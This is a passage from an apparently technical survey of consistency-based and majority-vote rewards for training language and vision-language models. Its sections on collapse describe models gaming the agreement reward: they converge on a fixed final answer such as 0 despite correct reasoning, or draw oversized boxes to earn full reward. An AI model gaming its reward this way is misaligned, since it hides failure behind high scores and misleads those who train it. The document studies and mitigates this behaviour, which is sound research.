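If rotating an image changed the correct answer, a correct response would be penalised, because the program marks responses to the rotated image against the original answer. Zou and colleagues therefore searched their 8,082 training questions for words such as "left", "top" and "clockwise", and used rotation only on the roughly 7,000 without them. This filter checks only the question's wording, so it can miss a diagram whose printed labels become hard to read when rotated.

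They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on these mathematics and logic problems and averaged its scores over a range of benchmarks:

| Training | Overall average |
|---|---|
| GRPO on original pictures | 54.91 |
| Paired views, no bonus | 55.35 |
| Bonus for any matching answers, right or wrong | 55.22 |
| Bonus for two correct answers, λ = 0.5 | 57.45 |

The full method scored 2.1 points higher than training on paired views without a bonus, but this probably overstates its advantage, because λ = 0.5 was the best of six positive values tried on the same benchmarks. The other five values averaged 56.15, only 0.8 points above training without a bonus.

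Some of the evidence behind the averages is also weak. The average mathematics and logic score rose from 50.6 with ordinary GRPO to 52.8, but about a third of this gain came from solving two more questions on one benchmark, whose scores move in steps of 3.3 points, which implies about 30 questions. On general benchmarks, the average rose from 67.8 with ordinary GRPO to 72.3, but the original model had already scored 71.8, so most of that gain came from avoiding the drop that ordinary GRPO had caused.

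The result for agreement without checking correctness also needs caution because its scores on a hallucination benchmark are identical to the full method's on every measure, which may be a copying error. Its average on mathematics and logic was 50.3, slightly below ordinary GRPO's, so the evidence still favours checking the answers.

ConsistRoll did make the model steadier under rotation. On 754 geometry questions from GeoQA, Zou and colleagues compared a 3-billion-parameter model's answers on original and rotated diagrams:

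| Training | Right, then wrong after rotation | Wrong, then right after rotation | Same result on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 57 | 82.1% |
| GRPO | 65 | 55 | 84.1% |
| ConsistRoll | 43 | 51 | 87.5% |

Two different wrong answers count as the same result here, so the last column doesn't measure how often the answers matched. The first column is more useful, and it fell by a third compared with GRPO. Replacing rotation with random noise gave smaller gains in mathematics and lowered the hallucination benchmark score below that of ordinary GRPO, which fits the earlier finding that the choice of transformation matters.

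### Changing the instructions around a picture

A model that answers questions about pictures can also fail because the instructions change. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, studied models trained with ground-truth rewards and then tested with reworded instructions and different answer formats. Their method, PIRL (Prompt-Invariant RLVR), changes the reward and adds a consistency loss.

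The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer in the requested format and 0 for any other answer, whether wrong or unreadable. PIRL gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a readable wrong answer and −1 for an unreadable one. It also adds up to 0.01 based on a separate language model's score for the meaning of the response.

This separation matters most when many responses are unreadable. Let p_f be the probability of a readable format and p_c the probability of a correct answer, and suppose the two are independent. The share of the usual reward's variance that reflects correctness among readable responses is

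(1 − p_c)/(1 − p_f p_c)

If half the answers are correct, this share is 95 per cent when 95 per cent of responses are readable, but 67 per cent when only half are.

As a side effect, the three-level reward can make the model more likely to give readable but wrong answers until it has learned the format. Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct, three are readable but wrong, and three are unreadable. The mean reward is −0.125, so GRPO's formula gives the readable but wrong rollouts a small positive advantage of 0.16.

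For the consistency loss, a program slightly alters the vectors that represent the instruction, searching for changes that lower the reward. Training then pulls the model's token probabilities under the altered instruction towards those under the original:

L_cons = average over tokens of KL(p_altered ‖ sg(p_original))

The picture and the question stay the same. PIRL also draws each instruction from five templates, which is ordinary augmentation. Tang and colleagues compared it with GRPO on one template and on the same five. These are averages for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, calculated from its scores on seven benchmarks of exam, medical and document questions:

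| Training | Training template | Other templates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 49.9% |
| GRPO, one template | 52.2% | 49.2% |
| GRPO, five templates | 51.5% | 50.4% |
| PIRL | 52.8% | 52.7% |

Ordinary GRPO made the model more accurate with its training template but slightly less accurate than the original model with other templates, while PIRL kept its gain. The pattern was similar but weaker with Qwen3-VL-8B, where GRPO lost 1.3 points on other templates, five-template GRPO lost 0.9 and PIRL lost 0.5.

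The results don't establish that the consistency loss was necessary. On the exam benchmarks, removing the altered instructions changed the average effect of new templates from +0.6 to 0.0 points, but the researchers treat differences below about 1.5 points as inconclusive. Five-template GRPO without PIRL's other changes lost only 0.6 points on those benchmarks. PIRL also helped little with larger changes. Converting multiple-choice questions from MathVista into open ones lowered accuracy by about 47 points with PIRL and 48 to 49 with GRPO.

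### Image tasks with a known answer

A program can also create questions with known answers by altering an image. For example, it can rotate a photograph by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and have the model identify the angle, or cut the photograph into tiles, shuffle them and have the model recover the original order. Computer vision researchers call these tasks *self-supervised* because the program that alters the image also supplies the label. SSL4RL, a 2025 method, uses such tasks to provide reinforcement-learning rewards for vision-language models.

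These rewards differ from rewards for agreement between two guesses because the target, like an answer key, doesn't depend on the model. If the program chooses among the four rotations with equal probability, any policy that ignores the picture, such as always answering "90 degrees", gets an average reward of 1/4. Under an agreement reward, the same constant answer would get 1.

VISE could use a known answer in the same way. A program could paste a cut-out object into a photograph, prompt the model to draw a box around it, and compare that box with the object's true position. If the object fills a box of 200 by 300 on the 1000-unit grid, a box around the whole picture has a GIoU of 0.06 and earns a reward of 0.53, well below the reward of 1 for a correct box. But pasted objects may have visible edges or unnatural lighting, and the model could learn to look for those.

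The main weakness of self-supervised tasks is that models can solve them with shortcuts. A model can often find an image's rotation angle from the sky or printed text without understanding the rest of the scene, and it can match tiles by the colours along their edges. Some pictures, such as a round plate seen from above, have no clear answer. The reward is reliable for the task it measures, but only a separate test can show whether the skill carries over to questions people ask.

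The difficulty of the puzzle also matters. Four tiles have 24 possible orders, so a model that guesses has about a 71 per cent chance of getting no correct order in eight rollouts, and GRPO would get no training signal from that picture. Partial credit for each correctly placed tile helps, and a model that always gives the same order still averages only one correct tile in four. Nine tiles have 362,880 orders, which makes an all-or-nothing reward almost useless at the start of training.

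Self-supervised tasks can complement invariance training. ConsistRoll rewards a model for giving the same answer to a geometry problem when the diagram is rotated, while the rotation task rewards it for detecting the rotation. One model can do both because the questions are different. The rotation task could also discourage the excessive invariance described earlier.

### Agreement on regions of a screen

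Models that operate computers have to find buttons and other elements in a screenshot. Given an instruction such as "save the file", the model draws a box around the element it would click. Requiring boxes to match exactly is too strict, because two boxes around the same button may differ by a few pixels.

A region-agreement reward solves this by voting on areas. The model draws K boxes for one instruction, and a program divides the screen into small cells and counts the boxes that cover each cell. If V(c) is the count for cell c, a box B_i containing |B_i| cells can receive

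r_i = (1/|B_i|) Σ_{c in B_i} V(c)/K

If five of eight boxes cover "Save" exactly and the other three cover "Save as", each of the first five gets a reward of 5/8 and each of the others gets 3/8. GRPO turns these rewards into the same advantages as a majority vote would give, so training favours "Save" even if the instruction was to save a copy under a new name.

If only one rollout draws an oversized box, the formula gives it a low reward because most of the cells in the box have few votes. But if every rollout draws a box around the whole screen, every cell has K votes and every rollout gets a reward of 1. When the boxes overlap only partly, the reward also favours a small box inside the area with the most votes. This does no harm when choosing where to click, but it makes the boxes less reliable for measuring an element's size.

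Voting among a model's predictions on a single screenshot can't reveal whether the model favors certain parts of the screen, because every prediction uses the same view. A developer can create other views by cropping the screenshot at several positions, keeping the target inside each crop, and mapping each predicted box back to the original coordinates before counting votes. Mirror flips are a poor choice because they make text hard to read. Resizing the browser window is more realistic, but it can rearrange the page, so no simple formula gives the target's new position.

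For web pages, a program often doesn't need to rely on agreement, because the browser has the position of every button and the program can check the model's box or click against it directly. Someone still has to supply or check which button each instruction refers to, but a few pages with known targets would show whether the region most predictions agree on is usually the right one.

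## How models raise agreement without becoming more correct

In some training runs, the model first became more accurate but later gave nearly the same answer to every question, which earns the full reward for agreement.

### Runs that ended in a fixed answer

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a majority-vote reward on DAPO, a set of 17,398 competition problems. They used RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each rollout's reward with the average of the others. Accuracy on three other sets of competition problems at first rose about as fast as with ground-truth rewards. It peaked between steps 400 and 600, at about 75 per cent of the accuracy ground-truth training eventually reached, and then fell sharply. Repeated practice on the same problems probably doesn't explain the fall, because each step used 16 problems, so by step 600 the model had seen at most 9,600, little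 more than half of DAPO.

As accuracy fell, the majority-vote reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped. The researchers read the outputs and found near-random text followed by the same final answer for almost every question. The reward depends only on the final answer, so once that answer no longer depends on the reasoning, only the small KL penalty keeps the reasoning readable.

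Rahman and colleagues found a case in which a model still reasoned correctly after training but no longer gave the answer it had derived. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions, taking the vote over 16 rollouts and updating on eight of them. The model improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. Their examples come from step 846, well beyond the 496 updates that the paper gives as its usual run length. One question was how much sucrose to add to 100 grams of water for a mole fraction of 0.0348. The model correctly calculated 0.2 moles × 342 grams per mole = 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. Another question was the top speed of a wheel driven by a torque τ₀ against friction of kω. The model correctly derived τ₀/k and again answered 0. All the rollouts agreed on 0, so they received the full reward.

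Agreement can also diverge from accuracy without such an obvious collapse. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same mathematics problems in the same order, once with a majority-vote reward and once with a ground-truth reward. Each step used 16 rollouts for each of 256 problems. The gap between the average reward and true accuracy on the training problems grew from 9 to 15 percentage points in the majority-vote run, while it stayed at 9 to 10 points in the ground-truth run.

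Agreement rose even when training used the ground-truth reward. Over 26 steps, the most common answer's share of the readable answers increased from 38 to 55 per cent. That answer was correct on 34 per cent of problems at the first step and 37 per cent at the last, a difference within sampling error. Rising agreement is therefore weak evidence that the most common answer is becoming more accurate, even when training doesn't reward agreement.

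### Why the leading answer gains

He and colleagues explain the process by following one question through repeated rounds of training. Let π_k be the policy at the start of round k, and suppose that training holds the vote fixed while it maximises

E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_k)

The best policy for that round is

π\*(y) = π_k(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the best policy because the objective can also be written as β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*). The KL term is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π\*.

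With a majority-vote reward, each matching rollout therefore gains a factor of e^(1/β) over each of the others. If p is the probability of the majority answer, one round changes its odds by

p/(1 − p) → e^(1/β) × p/(1 − p)

Suppose β = 1 and the most likely answer, which is wrong, has probability 0.40, while the correct answer has probability 0.30. Over three rounds, the wrong answer's probability rises to 0.64, 0.83 and 0.93, while the correct answer's falls to 0.18, 0.08 and 0.03.

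Theorem 1 of He and colleagues states where this ends. It has two conditions:

- The vote picks the same answer at every step.
- Every update increases the probability of that answer. The proof uses a stronger form, in which each update covers at least a fixed share η of the distance from the current probability to the best one for that round.

The probability of the first majority answer then approaches 1. Rollouts that end in that answer keep the same probabilities relative to one another as in the starting model.

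The theorem gives the rate of convergence as e^(−1/β), meaning that the remaining probability 1 − p shrinks by this factor at each step. The proof supports that rate only if every update reaches the best policy for its round. Otherwise, once p is close to 1, the factor is

1 − η(1 − e^(−1/β))

He and colleagues checked the process by training on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 rollouts per step. The majority answer never changed. On one problem, the probability of that answer rose from 13 per cent at the first step to 39 per cent at step 10, 91 per cent at step 20 and 99.8 per cent at step 50. Between steps 20 and 50, the combined probability of all other answers shrank by about 12 per cent per step. Convergence was therefore geometric, but far slower than the rate e^(−1/β) gives at the small values of β in common use.

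### Where a real run departs from the theorem

The derivation uses the current policy as the reference in each round, but many real runs keep the starting model as the reference throughout. This difference would matter a lot if β were 1, because the wrong answer's best value would stay at 0.64 however long training continued.

At β = 0.001, the value used by Shafayat et al. and Rahman et al., a KL penalty against a fixed reference model does almost nothing to stop the model from moving all its probability to one answer. If that answer starts at a probability of 0.40, the KL divergence is log(1/0.40) = 0.92, so the penalty is about 0.0009, while the reward rises by 0.6. If the starting model gives the answer only once in 10,000 rollouts, the penalty is still only about 0.009.

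When few rollouts vote, the winner can also change from one vote to the next. If two answers have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the less likely one wins outright in 26 per cent of votes among eight rollouts and ties in another 26 per cent. With 1,024 rollouts, it wins less than 0.1 per cent of the time. He and colleagues used 1,024 rollouts to check the first condition but usually trained with eight, so the vote was much more stable in their check than in their longer runs.

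The most important departure from the theorem is that a real run trains on many questions at once. If the theorem held separately for each question, every question would settle on its first majority answer. Accuracy on the training questions would usually rise from that of a single answer to that of the starting model's majority vote, then plateau. Accuracy can fall to nearly zero only if majority votes that were correct become wrong, which breaks the theorem's first condition.

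### The rise and fall in longer runs

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 DAPO problems and tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. At first, training with majority-vote rewards matched or beat training with ground-truth rewards on all three tests. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while test accuracy and the share of rewards that agreed with the answer key fell.

The researchers varied the sampling temperature, the number of rollouts, the strength of the KL penalty and the number of problems per update. Some of these choices delayed the decline considerably, but the model eventually degraded under nearly every setting. When they combined the most stable choices, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

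The starting model made a large difference. With majority voting, almost none of the rewards were correct by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and by step 40 for Llama-3.1-8B. A Qwen model already trained on written-out reasoning kept more than 80 per cent of its rewards correct throughout. A Llama model with additional supervised training still collapsed, but later than the base version.

In an extreme experiment, He and colleagues sampled eight rollouts for each of 1,024 problems, computed the majority votes once, and made 1,024 updates without sampling again. The majority-vote reward reached 1.0, but accuracy on all three competition tests dropped to zero. Reusing old rollouts this heavily could damage a model by itself, so we can't tell from this result how much of the harm came from wrong votes.

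He and colleagues also compared majority voting with four rewards for confidence, using the same model and training problems:

| Reward | What happened | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Slow decline | It scores only the final answer |
| Self-certainty, or distance from a uniform next-token distribution | Slow decline | It sharpens the policy less aggressively |
| Probability of the whole output | Very short answers | Every additional token lowers the product |
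| Low average token entropy | Repetitive text | Repeated tokens are easy to predict |
| High average log-probability | Repetitive text | Repeated tokens are easy to predict |

Arithmetic explains the last three rows. If every token has probability 0.9, a 10-token answer has probability 0.35 and a 100-token answer about 0.00003, so a reward for total probability favours short answers. Averaging over tokens removes this incentive but rewards repetition. If 100 tokens have an average entropy of 0.5 and the model adds 100 repeated tokens with almost no entropy, the average falls to about 0.25.

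This ranking of the rewards may not hold for other models. Rahman and colleagues tested majority voting and self-certainty on 1,024 problems. Self-certainty collapsed in every setting, in one case after about 200 steps. Majority voting gave lasting gains only with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model with extensive mathematical pretraining. Low token entropy is an unreliable sign of collapse, since the collapsed model in Shafayat and colleagues' study wrote high-entropy text before its fixed answer.

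### Training on one problem at a time

He et al. also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 randomly chosen MATH-500 problems, for 100 passes with eight rollouts per pass. The reward was the rollout's average log-probability, so this experiment tests sharpening in general, not majority voting.

On 22 of the 25 problems, training made the model more confident without changing whether its most likely output was correct. That output went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the two that improved, the highest-reward rollout was usually correct during training. On the one that got worse, it alternated between correct and incorrect.

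These results fit the theorem, but a second experiment is harder to explain with it. The researchers trained the model on each of six problems separately, all ones where the highest-reward rollout was mostly wrong, and tested it on two other problems. The model's answers to both test problems changed from wrong to right, so training that reinforced a wrong answer on one problem made the model better at another. However, the same two problems had also improved in the first experiment, so they may have been unusually easy to correct.

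The same thing happened with majority voting. He et al. selected 32 DAPO problems on which the most common answer among 64 rollouts was wrong and appeared in more than 40 per cent of them. During training, only one or two majority votes were correct in a few early steps, and none were correct after step 100. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 nevertheless improved. An account that follows each question separately can't explain the improvement, because almost every label was wrong.

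### What changes when the votes come from transformed views

When the votes on both wordings favour the same answer, version I of Co-rewarding multiplies that answer's odds by e^(1/β) on each wording, as before. The process changes only for questions on which the votes differ.

In the earlier labelled-test example, an ordinary majority-vote reward would reinforce wrong answers on 110 of the 300 original questions. With two wordings, the reward would initially push consistently towards a wrong answer only on the 42 shared mistakes. It would also push consistently towards the correct answer on fewer questions, 168 instead of 190.

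Transformed views can therefore delay the process and reduce the number of wrong answers it reinforces at the start. This fits Co-rewarding's results, which were stable on MATH but not on DAPO-14k. But training can still end in any of the same states, including one where the model answers 0 to every question.

Rewarding equivariance rules out some of these degenerate solutions but not all. A model that always picks the longest option in a multiple-choice question still gets the full reward when a program shuffles the options. So does a model that always draws a box around the whole image when the program mirrors the image.

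### Why many wrong labels can still produce a good update

Wilson and colleagues base their account on the fact that a model uses the same weights for every question. Each training step adds up the updates from a batch of questions and applies the total to the model, so most of the change in its answer to one question comes from the other questions. They contrast this account with explanations that consider one question at a time, including that of He and colleagues and the one behind CoVo, a reward based on the consistency of intermediate reasoning steps.

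For two Qwen3 models trained in batches of 64 to 128 questions, the researchers found that a question's own update caused 0.09 to 0.38 per cent of the change in the model's output on that question. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the share was 0.83 per cent in a batch of 64. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 of the questions used in the comparison. The researchers estimated that the combined majority-vote update would still raise the probability of a correct answer on 82 per cent of these questions.

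To compare majority voting with an answer key, write G_vote and G_gold for the total updates that the two rewards produce from the same rollouts. Then

G_vote = (1 − s) G_gold + E

where E is at right angles to G_gold. The number s measures shrinkage, which acts much like a lower learning rate. E is the misdirection, the part of the update that leads somewhere else. Its relative size is R = ‖E‖/‖G_gold‖.

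When the majority answer is correct, the two rewards are identical, so all of the error comes from questions with a wrong majority. The total error is larger when the errors from different questions point the same way. The sum of 100 equally large errors is 100 times as large as one error if they all point the same way, but typically only about 10 times as large if their directions are unrelated.

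Proposition 2 makes this exact. Let B be the number of questions in a batch and ε the share with a wrong majority. Let n_g be the typical length of one question's ground-truth update and n_e the typical length of the misdirection from one wrong majority. Let ρ_g be the average alignment between two questions' ground-truth updates, where 0 means that they share no direction and 1 means that they are identical, and let ρ_e be the same average for the errors. Then

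R² = ε (n_e²/n_g²) × [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g]

Suppose a batch has 256 questions, 30 per cent of them with wrong majorities, with equal lengths and ρ_g = 0.02. The denominator is then 1 + 255 × 0.02 = 6.1. If the errors share no direction, R² is 0.3/6.1 = 0.049 and R is 0.22. If ρ_e is 0.04, the numerator is multiplied by 1 + 75.8 × 0.04 = 4.03, so R² is 0.3 × 4.03/6.1 = 0.198 and R is 0.45.

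| Questions in the batch | R if ρ_e = 0 | R if ρ_e = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| 1,024 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.43 |

A larger batch removes errors that point in unrelated directions, no matter what share of the labels is wrong. It does little about errors that share a direction, which keep R from falling below ε(n_e/n_g)√(ρ_e/ρ_g), or 0.42 here.

Without shrinkage, a value of 0.45 turns the update by 24 degrees, compared with 13 degrees for 0.22, so most of the movement in a single step is still in the right direction. The error becomes dangerous if it recurs at every step and accumulates.

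### Measurements on five models

Even two ground-truth updates differ if they come from different questions, so Wilson and colleagues needed a benchmark for comparing the ground-truth and majority-vote updates. They split the questions into two halves and compared the ground-truth update on one half with both the ground-truth and majority-vote updates on the other. From these comparisons they estimated the cosine between the average ground-truth and majority-vote updates, correcting for the noise from sampling questions. A cosine of 1 means the updates point in the same direction, although sampling error can push an estimate above 1.

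| Starting model | Ground truth and ground truth | Majority vote and ground truth | Cosine without sampling noise (95 per cent interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.84 | 0.83 | 1.00 (0.99 to 1.01) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.61 | 0.60 | 1.00 (0.97 to 1.04) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.01 (0.97 to 1.02) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.00 (0.92 to 1.07) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.44 | 0.40 | 1.01 (0.94 to 1.07) |

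At the start of training, the majority-vote update pointed in nearly the same direction as the ground-truth update on all five models, because the errors from majority voting had much lower alignment than the ground-truth updates. In Qwen3-4B-Base, ground-truth updates had an average alignment of 0.022 on questions with a correct majority and 0.007 on the others. The errors had an alignment of 0.0004 or less, about the same as updates from a random reward.

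The researchers then corrupted the rewards from the answer key in two ways, using the same rollouts from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. One method flipped rewards at random. The other flipped about the same share by applying one rule to every question, which took reward away from the longest correct responses and gave it to the shortest incorrect ones.

| Share of rewards flipped | Cosine, random flips | Cosine, flips by length |
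|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Flipping rewards at random multiplies the expected update by 1 − 2ε, where ε is now the share of rewards flipped, without changing its direction. When 30 per cent of rewards are flipped, the update is 40 per cent of its original size. When the same share was flipped according to the length rule, the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction.

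The main comparison is limited because it leaves out questions on which every rollout was right or every rollout was wrong, since a ground-truth reward produces no update there. This excludes questions the model never solved, where a majority vote can only reward a wrong answer. When the researchers included all 256 questions for Qwen3-4B-Base, the cosine stayed near 1, at 0.985, but R rose from 0.43 to 0.75. The average direction was still about right, but each batch had much more error.

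The researchers trained only Qwen3-4B-Base, for 26 steps, and Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. R rose to 0.62 at step 10, for reasons the researchers can't explain, then fell to 0.24 by step 20. The errors also tended slightly to accumulate. Between steps 3 and 11, the errors of different steps had an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for the ground-truth updates.

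After 20 steps of majority-vote training, a vote among 64 answers was correct on 77.2 per cent of MATH-500 problems, up from 74.7 per cent. With ground-truth training, it was correct on 84.5 per cent. Majority-vote training raised the accuracy of single answers much more, by 24 points. The model had mainly learned to give its usual majority answer more often.

The trained model had also learned something that carried over between problems. The starting model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems, almost none of which were in the training data. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, the majority answer was correct on 13 of those 66, or 20 per cent, compared with the 7 per cent that resampling alone would produce.

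### When the errors point the same way

The two accounts describe different parts of the same process. He and colleagues are right that a vote contains no information about which answer is correct, and that repeated reinforcement makes a model more certain. Wilson and colleagues explain why accuracy can still rise. Early in training, correct votes on many questions reinforce shared habits, such as finishing a calculation and stating the result, while wrong votes mostly reinforce unrelated mistakes that cancel out.

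The gradient results don't rule out a later collapse, because Wilson and colleagues' measurements end at step 20, while Shafayat and colleagues' model peaked after 400 steps. Neither group measured the alignment of errors during a collapse, but the formula suggests how one could begin.

Suppose the model occasionally answers 0. On an easy question, most votes go to the correct answer, so a few zeros make no difference. On a hard question, the answers may be so scattered that 0 wins with 20 per cent of the votes. The reward then raises the probability of writing 0 as the final answer. If 0 also wins on another hard question, the update is much the same, because the model writes the same token in the same place. These updates add up across questions, unlike updates towards a mistaken 14 on one question and a mistaken 35 on another. As the model answers 0 more often on all questions, 0 wins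 more votes, and both ε and ρ_e rise. Eventually 0 can overtake correct answers that used to win, which would explain how accuracy falls below its starting level.

A shared misconception can have the same effect even when the wrong answers differ. A model that forgets the lost wage in Sam's problem will probably forget it in similar problems with other wages and fines, and get a different wrong number each time. Each wrong vote still rewards the same faulty step, so the updates push the model in the same direction. Wilson and colleagues predict that label-free training will fail on misconceptions of this kind, but didn't test this prediction.

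The number of wrong labels therefore doesn't predict failure well by itself. For some training questions, Rahman and colleagues replaced the correct answer with the model's most common wrong answer. On mathematics and science, Qwen models kept their gains with up to 70 per cent of the labels wrong, while Llama models got worse at 50 per cent. On mathematics, Llama fitted the wrong labels almost as easily as the correct ones. Llama's errors had looked harmless in the gradient measurements, but those covered only the start of training.

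Training on the same questions many times doesn't always harm a model. Wilson and colleagues expect it to make errors accumulate, but a model trained by He and colleagues improved during 600 passes over 32 questions whose majority answers were wrong. With so few questions, the rollouts probably soon agreed completely. That would have made their rewards equal and stopped the updates before the errors could spread.

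Developers choosing between transformations will probably gain more from one that disrupts a bias the model shows across many questions. Shuffling answer options, for example, exposes a preference for the first position, which skews the model's answers the same way on every question. Rewording mainly exposes mistakes tied to one phrasing, and if these mistakes differ from question to question, many of them would cancel out in a large batch anyway.

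## Preventing collapse and testing what caused a gain

A model that answers 0 to every question earns the full reward only because the same model supplies the pseudo-labels. The simplest safeguard is to compute the labels once, before training. If the starting model's votes label 20 of 1,000 questions 0, a model that always answers 0 earns an average reward of 0.02 instead of 1.

### Frozen pseudo-labels

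Shafayat and colleagues tested frozen labels on the DAPO problems by storing the majority votes of the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and training against those answers. Training was much more stable than with votes from the changing policy, and performance was comparable. Freezing the votes adds one round of sampling before training but removes the need to vote at every step.

However, freezing the labels makes their mistakes permanent. In the earlier example of a labelled test, the model got 110 of 300 original questions wrong. Training against its frozen answers would reward those 110 wrong answers for the whole run, even if the model later learned to solve some of the questions.

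*Learning via Self-Consistency for Diffusion-based Video Reasoning* (Ni, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used frozen targets for MiniMax-H3, a 33-billion-parameter model that answers by generating video. In one task, the model puts a red mask over the object that a phrase describes. In another, it moves a figure through a maze without entering a hole. In the third, it puts a blue dot on a target object, or leaves the picture unchanged if the target is absent. A program then reads the mask, path or dot from the video.

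Two correct masks rarely match exactly, so each task needs its own voting rule. For masks, the model generates ten videos, and the consensus includes each pixel that is painted in at least nine of them. For dots, at least nine must fall close together; otherwise, the consensus is that the target is absent. For maze training, one path must appear at least three times among eight, and more often than any other.

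Ni and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on the original model's consensus answers. They then had the fine-tuned model vote once on each training input, stored the resulting answer, and used reinforcement learning to reward each new video for matching it.

They froze the answers because directly rewarding agreement can lead to outputs that are consistent but wrong, such as empty masks. They report no run with moving targets, so this risk is untested in their setup. Under the nine-of-ten rule, a pixel that the model paints in 90 per cent of videos survives about 74 per cent of votes. If the model then learned to paint it at that rate, it would survive only 21 per cent of the next votes. Repeated voting could therefore shrink a mask to nothing.

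These are the results on inputs kept out of training. Mask overlap is the average intersection over union with the correct mask:

| Method | Search accuracy | Valid maze paths | Mask overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, one video | 48.4% | 59.1% | 0.402 |
| Original model, vote over ten videos | 98.7% | 82.2% | 0.497 |
| After fine-tuning, one video | 78.2% | 66.1% | 0.473 |
| After reinforcement learning, one video | 99.1% | 95.6% | 0.582 |

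The final model did better with one video than the original did with ten, so frozen targets don't limit a model to the accuracy of the first vote. One reason may be that the targets came from the fine-tuned model, which was already better than the original.

Ni and colleagues also trained the maze model with a ground-truth reward, starting from the same fine-tuned model. With this reward, 1.1 per cent of its paths were invalid, compared with 4.4 per cent with the consensus reward. Most of the failures with the consensus reward were on mazes where all four test videos entered the same hole.

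Shared errors were more common in masks, where only 64.6 per cent of the pixels painted in all ten videos lay inside the correct object. Ni and colleagues did not try a ground-truth reward on this task, where it would probably have helped most. They used a small labelled set to choose the voting thresholds, so the method needed a few labels even though the reward did not.

### Slower labels and a KL penalty

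A slowly updated teacher, as in version II of Co-rewarding, lets labels improve without following every change in the policy. With update rate α, the share of the teacher's weights that predates a given step halves after about ln 2/(1 − α) steps, which is 69 steps for α = 0.99 and about 6,900 for α = 0.9999. The teacher still follows a policy that collapses and stays collapsed, so the slow update only gives time to notice the problem. It also requires a second copy of the model and a second set of rollouts, which is worthwhile when a labelled sample shows that new votes are more accurate than the stored ones.

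A KL penalty is a weaker safeguard, since He and colleagues found that it only postpones the decline. A penalty strong enough to hold back a wrong answer also holds back a correct one. Suppose an answer starts with probability 0.40 and always wins the vote. With a fixed reference model and a penalty weight of β = 2.5, the optimal probability for that answer is 0.50, whether it is right or wrong, and with β = 0.001 it is practically 1. Monitoring divergence from the starting model as a warning sign is therefore more useful than penalizing it.

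### Small and easy training sets

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority-vote rewards on 32, 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 or 16,384 DAPO problems. Every run took 600 steps of 32 problems each, so the smallest set was repeated 600 times and the largest was used just over once. Training was stable with 32 and 128 problems but collapsed with every larger set, as the reward rose while correctness fell. The results for 32 and 512 problems held across all three random seeds.

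They suggest that training on a small set of problems changes the model's behaviour on a few problems without changing its general habits. After 600 steps, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. A twofold difference seems modest for such different outcomes, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. Shafayat and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that the rollouts on a small set soon agree and the updates stop.

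Small sets suit test-time training, where the model trains on the same questions it has to answer. He and colleagues trained the same model on the 40 problems of AMC 2023. Accuracy rose and then held steady on both those problems and AIME 2024. When they trained it on the full DAPO set with the same batch size, accuracy declined as usual.

Difficulty matters as well as size. Shafayat and colleagues kept the easiest third of DAPO, about 5,800 problems, and trained for three passes, or about 1,090 steps. Neither Qwen2.5-Math-7B nor Qwen3-14B-Base collapsed, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B did about as well as with ground-truth training on the full set. Ranking problems by the share of votes for the leading answer needs no labels and worked as well as ranking them by true accuracy. But filtering by vote share also keeps problems on which the model is confidently wrong. The reward soon reached about 0.9,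 which left little to learn from, and the researchers note that longer training could still cause a collapse.

### Watching individual questions with TTRL-Guard

Average accuracy can hide losses on individual questions. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked each question while three models trained with TTRL, the majority-vote method. Overall, the models could solve 44.5 per cent of the questions both before and after training. They learned to solve another 0.7 per cent and got worse on 21.6 per cent.

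The loss was greatest for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, where the model got worse at 53.8 per cent of questions and newly learned 0.2 per cent. Yet its reported accuracy rose from 43.9 to 52.1 per cent. If both results come from the same checkpoint, most of the losses must have been small. Otherwise, the accuracy must have been measured earlier in the run than the question counts.

To catch such losses without labels, Lin and colleagues measure the *flip rate*, the share of recent steps at which a question's majority answer changed. The rate is high while no single answer dominates and falls once one does, usually before test accuracy drops. On its own, it can't show whether the dominant answer is right.

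Their method, TTRL-Guard, makes three changes to training:

- It gives a question less weight while its flip rate is high. The main factor is 1 − λ × (flip rate), so with λ = 0.5, a label that changed in 4 of the last 10 steps gets a weight of 0.8. This weight has to multiply the loss. Multiplying every reward in a group by 0.8 would have no effect, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.
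- While the flip rate is high, it also rewards any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes. This can keep a correct minority answer alive, but a wrong one gets the same help.
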